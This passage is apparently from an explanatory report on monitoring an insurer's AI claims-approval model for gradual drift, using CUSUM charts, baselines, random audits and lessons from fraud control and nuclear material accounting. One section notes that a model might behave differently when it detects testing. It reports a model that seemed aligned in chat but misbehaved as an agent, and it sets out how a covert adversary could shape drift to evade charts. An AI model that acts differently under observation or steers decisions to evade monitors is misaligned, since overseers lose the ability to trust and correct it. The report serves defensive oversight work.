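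Rolling baselines are useful because many changes are legitimate. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated five AI agents that answered 50 questions and learned from one another. The correct answers to ten of the questions changed over time, so agents that never updated their memories fell to about 20% accuracy on those ten. Agents that did update them stayed much more accurate, but a chart with fixed limits repeatedly raised false alarms about them. Recalculating the limits from the previous 200 steps largely eliminated these alarms. The recalculated limits also adjusted to a harmful change spread over 800 steps, so the chart mostly missed it. Helm and colleagues conjecture that every monitor faces this trade-off between accepting legitimate change and detecting slow, harmful change.

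Seasons cause similar trouble for an insurer. Suppose winter illness raises the deserved approval rate to 32% for 13 weeks. A CUSUM with a fixed 30% baseline, tuned to 31%, would typically raise an alarm about six weeks into every winter. Staff who learn to ignore the winter alarm might also ignore an alarm caused by real drift.

### Ways to run both

An insurer can use both baselines, because a rolling baseline with a short window suits sudden changes, such as a new model release, and the launch baseline suits slow ones. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which small windows are better at catching sudden drift but likely to miss gradual drift. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), a study of e-commerce data, used both kinds of baseline and found that the fixed one took much less computation. But it applied them to different datasets, so its results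 can't show which one detects more drift.

Comparing with the same weeks of the previous year is a useful compromise. It removes a winter peak that recurs every year, and a drift of 0.1 points a week produces a gap of 5.2 points after a year, instead of 0.8. The insurer needs a full year of records before it can start, and an early or unusually bad winter will still look like drift.

Another option is to keep the launch baseline but set a tolerance, as in the tests that compare two periods. *Multiscale detection of practically significant changes in a gradually varying time series* (Bastian and Dette, 2025) tests whether a gradually changing average has ever moved further from a benchmark than a chosen tolerance. In its example, the average is global temperature, the benchmark is the pre-industrial level, and the tolerance is the Paris Agreement's 1.5-degree limit. The test averages the data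 over every stretch, from short to long, and compares each average with the benchmark. Short stretches can catch a brief excursion, and long ones add up the evidence for a small, lasting one. The test requires stronger evidence from short stretches because they are the most numerous and would otherwise produce most of the false alarms.

An insurer with no natural tolerance can work out which tolerances the data rule out. The test is meant for a completed record, so an insurer that repeated it every week would need a stricter limit.

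The insurer can also replace the baseline when it has a good reason. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) did this for a monitor of chest X-rays at Massachusetts General Hospital, where the last three months of 2020 became the new reference period on January 1, 2021. The paper recommends replacing the baseline only after the drift has stabilized and someone has audited it. This avoids the main danger of a rolling baseline, which is that every change enters the baseline without review. The insurer should still keep the launch figure, because accepted rises can add up over several replacements, just as they can over several model updates.

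### Why false alarms come too often

Correlation between weeks can cause false alarms, as clumps of claims within a week do. A flu outbreak that lasts a month is one example. Xie adds that people adapt their requests to a language model's earlier answers, so its outputs are correlated too. Suppose each week's approval rate has a correlation of 0.3 with the previous week's, and the correlation shrinks geometrically as the gap between weeks grows. The standard deviation of a total over many weeks is then 36% larger than it would be if the weeks were independent. A CUSUM tuned to 31% and set for one false alarm in ten years would instead raise one about every 18 months.

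Bastian and Dette allow for correlation by estimating the noise from differences between neighboring blocks of data. An insurer could do the same with four-week blocks of old records. A slow drift barely affects the estimate, because the underlying rate changes little from one block to the next.

Liang and colleagues caution that with correlated data, a long average wait before a false alarm, even if correct, does not guarantee a low chance of one. If half of all charts raised a false alarm after one year and the other half after 19 years, the average wait would be ten years, but the insurer would have an even chance of a false alarm within a year. They suggest limiting the chance of a false alarm in any period of a given length.

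A longer baseline period makes the starting rate more certain, but the model may drift during it. A full year of claims cuts the standard error from 0.4 points to 0.2. If the model is already drifting during that year, the average will be about 32.7% instead of 30%, and the baseline will include the first year's drift. The insurer can avoid this by running the model on a year of old claims before launch, as long as the new claims resemble them.

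Old records can also help estimate how often a chart raises false alarms, but there are rarely enough of them for a precise estimate. If a chart raises none in 12 separate test records, the true rate could still be as high as 22% per record, at 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that the yearly chance of a false alarm is below 5%, an insurer would need 59 separate years without one.

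### One chart or a hundred

A drift may affect only one kind of claim. If the insurer receives 100 kinds, with ten claims of each a week, and the approval rate for one kind rises by 0.5 percentage points a week, the overall rate rises by only 0.005 points a week.

| What the insurer watches | Weeks to alarm | That kind's approval rate by then | Extra approvals by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| The total only | 125 | 92% | 390 |
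| 100 charts, each with the usual threshold | 27 | 44% | 19 |
| 100 charts, with a stricter threshold | 34 | 47% | 30 |

With the usual threshold, each chart raises a false alarm about once in 33 years, but 100 of them together raise one about every 17 weeks. The stricter threshold restores the overall figure of 33 years and adds about seven weeks to the detection delay. The added delay is this small because the threshold grows only with the logarithm of the number of charts. These figures use a bell curve as a rough approximation for ten weekly decisions, so the insurer should check the thresholds by simulation.

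If every kind of claim drifted by 0.1 points a week, a chart of the total would show the drift much sooner than the separate charts, so the insurer needs both. The X-ray study found that monitoring each site separately revealed patterns that a combined measure could hide.

### Two disappointing results

Tests of Farran's calibration monitor, PITMonitor, show that partial drift can slow detection badly. Farran used 10,000 artificial data streams, each with 2,500 observations before a change and 2,500 after. The comparison method, ADWIN, keeps a window of recent results and drops the older part when its average differs from that of the newer part.

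| Change | Average delay, PITMonitor | Average delay, ADWIN |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden, affecting all cases | 77 observations | 27 observations |
| Half strength for 500 observations, then full | 189 observations | 27 observations |
| Confined to some cases at first, then spreading in stages | 1,919 observations | 115 observations |

PITMonitor raised false alarms in 3.8% of streams, within its 5% limit, and caught the change in all the others. But it needed more than three-quarters of the available data to detect the spreading change. ADWIN was faster and raised false alarms in only 0.9% of streams. PITMonitor's advantage is that its limit on false alarms holds however long monitoring lasts, whereas ADWIN's false alarms can accumulate in a longer stream. None of the three changes was a steady ramp, so the experiment gives little evidence about the delay in the running example.

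The second result comes from *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026). Three language models, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B, had to keep track of things like budgets and warehouse stock over 100-turn conversations. When each model saw the whole conversation, its accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, even when the questions got no harder. A monitor needs a period of normal behavior to learn from, and here the decline began before there was one. Measures that don't require knowing the right answer didn't help. As GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell, its repeated answers became more alike, which a monitor could mistake for reliability.

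Şenol then removed the collapse by giving the models a correct summary of the task instead of the conversation history. The only drift left was a planned change in difficulty. A CUSUM rule developed on GPT-4o-mini caught the change within 33 turns in 6 of 18 conversations with Llama and 1 of 18 with Gemma, partly because the monitor could not raise an alarm before turn 40 and some changes came at turn 34. A later version without that restriction caught the change in 14 of the 18 Llama conversations, but it raised false alarms in 3 of the 12 conversations where the difficulty never changed.

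The main obstacle was the small amount of data. In simulations with accuracy starting at 80%, the smallest drop that a single conversation could reliably catch was about 50 points. Pooling six conversations reduced this to 20 points, and pooling 18 reduced it to 10. An insurer with 1,000 claims a week has far more data, so the low catch rates don't apply to it. The failure to transfer between models is more relevant, because an insurer that replaces its model should recalibrate its charts on the new one and should not assume that the first weeks after launch are normal.

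### Setting the threshold by cost

The examples use ten years between false alarms only for convenience. Farran advises basing the false-alarm limit on how many false alarms the operator can tolerate over the long run, not on convention. An insurer can also compare costs. Suppose a wrongly approved claim costs $1,000, investigating an alarm costs $20,000, a drift like the one in the running example begins every two years, and all the extra approvals it causes are wrong.

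| Average wait for a false alarm | Weeks to catch the drift | Extra approvals per drift | Yearly cost of false alarms | Yearly cost of wrong approvals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 11 | 75 | $20,000 | $37,500 | $57,500 |
| 10 years | 17 | 150 | $2,000 | $75,000 | $77,000 |
| 100 years | 19 | 200 | $200 | $100,000 | $100,200 |

Allowing one false alarm a year is the cheapest of the three options. Allowing four a year would cost more overall, since the investigations alone would cost $80,000. If a wrong approval cost only $100, one false alarm every ten years would be the cheapest option, at $9,500 a year. The frequency of drift is the least certain figure, so the insurer should try several values and see whether the choice changes.

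The insurer could use a lower alarm threshold if investigations were cheaper. It could respond to each alarm by resubmitting old claims to the model, and call in experts only if the approval rate on those claims had risen too. But an early alarm requires a more precise check. After 11 weeks the rate has risen by only 1.1 points, and detecting a rise that small with 80% probability takes about 3,200 old claims, instead of the 1,000 in the earlier example.

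## Drift by someone who knows they are being watched

The delays calculated so far assume that nobody is adjusting the drift to avoid the insurer's checks. But approvals are worth money, and several parties could influence them. Clinics can change the claims they send, an employee or supplier can alter the model, and the model itself might decide cases differently when there are signs that it is being tested.

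The evidence is strongest for people who submit claims, because fraud researchers have watched them adapt for decades. Suppliers have also tampered with decision tools, though there is less evidence of this. In 2020 the US medical-records company Practice Fusion admitted taking kickbacks from an opioid maker in return for designing alerts that encouraged doctors to prescribe opioids. The alerts were ordinary software rather than a gradually changing AI model, but a supplier of AI models could have the same motive.

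The evidence about models comes from experiments. Models can often recognize tests, and one model that looked aligned in chat tests misbehaved when acting as an agent. Neither finding shows that a deployed model has deliberately and gradually shifted its decisions.

### How people adapt to fraud controls

*Statistical Fraud Detection* (Bolton and Hand, 2002) says that criminals change their methods once they know which detection technique investigators are using. Investigators also have to keep older techniques running, because new offenders who don't know about them keep arriving. Outsiders find it hard to judge how well the techniques work, because companies avoid publishing details that would help criminals.

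Recent European payment data fit this account. EU rules introduced in 2020 require strong customer authentication for many electronic payments, which usually means the customer confirms the payment in a second way, such as on a phone. The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025) and the European Central Bank found that the rules had helped reduce fraud, especially on cards. But newer frauds often target exempt payments or trick customers into authorizing the payment. Total losses rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024, though they remained around 0.002% of the value of all payments.

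Some offenders test what will be caught before they act. *Trident* (2026), a paper on malware detection, cites earlier work which found that malware authors often submit early versions to public scanning services and revise them until the scanners no longer flag them. An insurer that gave instant answers to unlimited trial claims would let clinics test and revise their claims in the same way.

Some defenders adapt as well. *FraudFox* (2026) describes a system at an online retailer that keeps changing how it combines several fraud indicators. The retailer's losses fell visibly after the system went live, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes.

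Medicare's ambulance payments show how much favorable decisions can increase when billers discover that a check is weak. Medicare pays for ambulance rides to kidney dialysis only if the patient has no other safe way to travel, but for years it rarely checked. Eliason, League and colleagues (2025) found in *Ambulance Taxis* that rides more than tripled between 2003 and 2014, while the number of patients with kidney failure grew by 54%. Medicare then began requiring advance approval, state by state, and rides fell by 68%, with no sign of harm to patients.

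Growth in patient numbers accounts for at most about half of the 2014 rides. Removing the rest would have cut rides roughly in half, but they fell by 68%, which suggests that some rides were already unnecessary in 2003 or that the new rule also blocked some legitimate ones. A monitor that used 2003 as its baseline might have treated fraud as normal.

The mix of billers can also change. *Competition and Fraud in Health Care* (Diwan, Eliason and colleagues, 2026) studied medical equipment suppliers after Medicare replaced fixed prices with competitive bidding. Fraudulent suppliers had lower costs, so they gained market share as honest ones left. An insurer that cut the prices it pays could see more bad claims even if no clinic changed its behavior.

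Adaptation is hardest to detect when the data still looks normal. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* points out that fraudsters try to match the statistical profile of legitimate transactions, which defeats any monitor that looks only at incoming cases. They can also corrupt what a model learns, and this may go unnoticed until the correct answers arrive.

### A limit that no chart can beat

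In *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025) studied how well the CUSUM, the running total of evidence for a change, performs against an adversary who knows how often it raises false alarms and can choose the size of the change accordingly.

For a change of fixed size, the detection delay grows only with the logarithm of *γ*, the average time between false alarms, so an operator can make false alarms much rarer with little added delay. The adversary can make the delay grow in proportion to *γ*, and in the extreme case the alarm comes no sooner than a false alarm would have.

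A change that small does little harm while it lasts. Ramtin and colleagues therefore measure total harm as the size of the change multiplied by the delay, and prove that the greatest possible harm grows with √*γ*. The square root appears because random variation moves a running total by an amount proportional to the square root of the time elapsed, so harm on that scale is hard to tell from chance.

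In the running example, where a model normally approves 300 of 1,000 claims a week, their formulas give these averages:

| Average wait for a false alarm | Extra approvals before the alarm, sudden rise to 33% | Extra approvals before the alarm, most harmful constant rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 54 | 80 |
| 10 years | 86 | 250 |
| 100 years | 118 | 800 |

Making false alarms ten times rarer adds about 32 extra approvals if the rise is fixed at 33%, but multiplies the harm by about 3.2 if an adversary chooses the rise.

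The last column describes the best possible chart, a CUSUM tuned to exactly the rise that occurs. The insurer doesn't know the size of that rise in advance, so a real chart would do worse. With ten years between false alarms, a CUSUM tuned to 31% would allow up to about 340 extra approvals on average, and one tuned to 33% up to about 590.

Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, extended the result to data that arrive as separate observations, such as claims, and to other measures of harm. If harm is proportional to *D*^*ρ*, where *D* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and *ρ* is between 0 and 1, the greatest harm grows as *γ*^(1−*ρ*). *D* grows roughly with the square of a small rise, so harm proportional to the rise itself corresponds to *ρ* = 1/2, and the greatest harm again grows as the square root of *γ*.

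Both papers are theoretical and assume independent observations and a constant change. Someone who could see the chart and keep adjusting to it might do more harm, so the insurer should restrict access to it. A better formula for combining the same approvals and refusals would not remove the limit, so the insurer has to accept more false alarms or gather other evidence.

### What nuclear inspectors learned about slow losses

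Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar problem for decades. A plant that reprocesses spent fuel handles large amounts of plutonium, and someone could remove it a little at a time. Inspectors compare measurements of what entered, left and remained:

missing material = starting stock + material received − material shipped − ending stock

In nuclear material accounting, measurement errors make the calculated loss differ from zero even when nothing is missing. *Hybrid Statistical Testing for Nuclear Material Accounting Data and/or Process Monitoring Data* (Burr, Hamada and colleagues, 2015) considers a plant that processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, with a standard error of 0.3%, or 24 kilograms. A yearly test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 95% chance of catching a loss of 3.3 standard errors, which is about 79 kilograms (the paper mistakenly gives 92). Inspectors consider 8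 kilograms enough for a possible weapon.

More frequent checks help mainly against sudden losses. Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg (1985), in *Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material*, explain that if a thief spreads the losses in the way that is hardest to detect, the best test uses only the total for the whole period and ignores the intermediate results. That total isn't available until the end, which conflicts with the need for a quick answer.

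They calculated how several tests would perform over 60 accounting periods of five working days each, with a 5% chance of a false alarm across all 60 periods.

| Test | Chance of catching 50 kg lost in two short bursts | Chance of catching 500 kg lost steadily throughout |
|---|---|---|
| One total at the end | 9% | 94% |
| CUSUM of the ordinary balances | 9% | 94% |
| CUSUM of the adjusted balances | over 99% | 26% |

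Each adjusted balance is that period's balance minus the value predicted from earlier balances. The subtraction removes lasting measurement errors, which makes a sudden loss stand out. It also removes much of a loss that has continued since the first period, just as a rolling baseline absorbs a steady drift. Avenhaus and colleagues found no test that was best for every pattern of loss, and they recommend running one of each type.

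Surveillance at the start can make a long-term comparison more sensitive. *Evaluation of Test- and Estimation Procedures for the Detection of Material Losses*, a German report, proposes guarding a plant closely enough during an initial period to guarantee that no material goes missing. Analysts can then allow for constant measurement errors when they check later, longer periods. An insurer's equivalent is a launch baseline that experts have audited.

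Fixed reporting dates are another weakness. Burr and colleagues calculate that a loss with a 95% chance of detection within one accounting year has only a 75% chance if it is split evenly across two consecutive years. A continuous CUSUM, which runs across the year-end, raises this to 79%, and adding a yearly CUSUM raises it to 88%. However, the paper also gives 89% for the continuous CUSUM alone, so the benefit of combining them is unclear. A moving 12-month total catches the loss 95% of the time, but only if the inspector knows that the loss will last 12 months.

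An insurer could reasonably run a weekly CUSUM to detect changes quickly and a moving yearly total to detect slow drift, both measured against the launch baseline. It would have to divide the number of false alarms it allows between the two tests.

### What each defense takes for granted

A launch baseline works only if the model was behaving properly at launch and nobody can rewrite the record later. An independent audit can check the behavior, and keeping a copy of the record where the people who run the model can't alter it protects against rewriting. *Who Audits the Auditor?* (2026) proposes storing evidence of a fraud detector's decisions on a blockchain, a shared ledger designed to make tampering evident. Such a ledger preserves wrong decisions along with right ones, and its security depends on whoever manages the cryptographic keys.

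Random audits require weaker assumptions about the model. If the insurer picks the cases after the decisions are made, neither an employee nor a model can know in advance which ones will be audited. The insurer still has to trust its reviewers and prevent anyone it might be investigating from controlling the selection.

Audits also reduce how much harm can go undetected. Suppose 5% of approvals are wrong at launch and experts review 50 random approvals a week without making mistakes. With ten years between false alarms, the formulas of Ramtin and colleagues put the greatest average harm at about 170 wrong approvals, compared with 250 for the best chart of the approval rate. Reviewing 200 approvals a week would halve the figure of 170.

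But a random sample may contain few cases from a single dishonest clinic. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes how nuclear inspectors deal with this by combining two kinds of check. They make quick, rough measurements of many containers to find large amounts missing from a few. They also measure a random sample more precisely to find small amounts missing from many. An insurer could combine automatic charts for each clinic with careful review of a random sample.

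Unpublished fixed probes work only if the model and its supplier can't recognize them. An insurer that rents its model shows the supplier every probe it runs, so it should keep drawing new probes from old claims. Even secret probes can't detect whether clinics have changed the claims they submit.

Independent data help if the person steering the decisions doesn't control every source. *Verification of the near real time accountancy data* analyzes a plant operator who may falsify measurements. The operator has to keep the false figures consistent with one another, which gives inspectors more chances to detect them. Inspectors also use seals and cameras, according to *Nuclear Security Applications of Antineutrino Detectors* (2009). An insurer could use laboratory results and pharmacy records in a similar way.

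A second source is useful only if it measures what is being checked. Burr and colleagues note that tank gauges record the volume and density of a solution, not its plutonium content, so normal readings don't prove that the plutonium is there. Similarly, a detailed medical note doesn't prove that the patient had the condition.

Whistleblowers can supply evidence missing from the data, such as a manager's instructions, but someone has to know about the wrongdoing and have a reason to report it. US law lets whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf and keep 15 to 30% of the money recovered. *Fighting Health Care Fraud* (Leder-Luis, 2026) compares Medicare spending after four groups of such cases with estimates of what spending would have been without them. The cases recovered $1.9 billion and deterred an estimated $19 billion or slightly less in further spending over five years.

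The cases behind that average differ widely. One group, about hospitals manipulating extra payments for unusually expensive patients, accounts for $17.5 billion of the savings, while the cases about Botox had no deterrent effect. Leder-Luis, who is also deputy executive director of a White House anti-fraud task force, argues that lawsuits work against large firms because those firms have assets and can't easily close. Civil suits against the ambulance companies had no measurable effect, and criminal cases reduced payments by only about 20%. If no one causes a model's drift, there may be no one who could report it.

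### Proving intent and limiting harm

Bolton and Hand conclude that statistical analysis alone can seldom establish fraud. One reason is that when fraud is rare, most of the records a test flags can be legitimate, as in the earlier example of hospitals flagged for high codes.

Even proof that a treatment was unnecessary doesn't establish intent. In *Reducing Waste through Anti-Fraud Enforcement*, Howard and Leder-Luis studied lawsuits against hospitals accused of admitting too many emergency patients. Admission rates fell by 3.6 percentage points after the suits and death rates did not rise, which is good evidence that many of the admissions were unnecessary. But accused providers often say that the treatment was appropriate in their judgment, and admission figures can't show what a doctor believed.

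An insurer can limit the harm without settling that question. The nuclear system bases its goals on how much material could make a weapon and how quickly someone could convert it. An insurer can likewise decide how many wrong approvals it can tolerate and choose its charts and audits to match. In the example, if each wrong approval costs $1,000, the best chart would limit the average cost of the worst constant rise to about $250,000, whereas the cost would keep growing without monitoring.

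Medicare also acts before it has proved intent. Leder-Luis reports that it suspended payments to more than 1,000 hospices in six months, partly based on data. Hospices care for people whom doctors expect to die within six months, and at some of these firms every patient had lived longer. Suspension can ruin an honest provider, as it did in New Mexico, but an insurer can send borderline claims to human reviewers or go back to an earlier version of the model without accusing anyone.

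This makes monitoring worthwhile even if it never identifies a culprit. But the limit applies only until the next alarm. If an insurer resets its chart without finding the cause, the same person can begin again. Some ambulance companies that closed after prosecutions, for example, reopened under the owners' relatives. The insurer therefore also needs evidence of who was responsible, such as access logs, messages and testimony.
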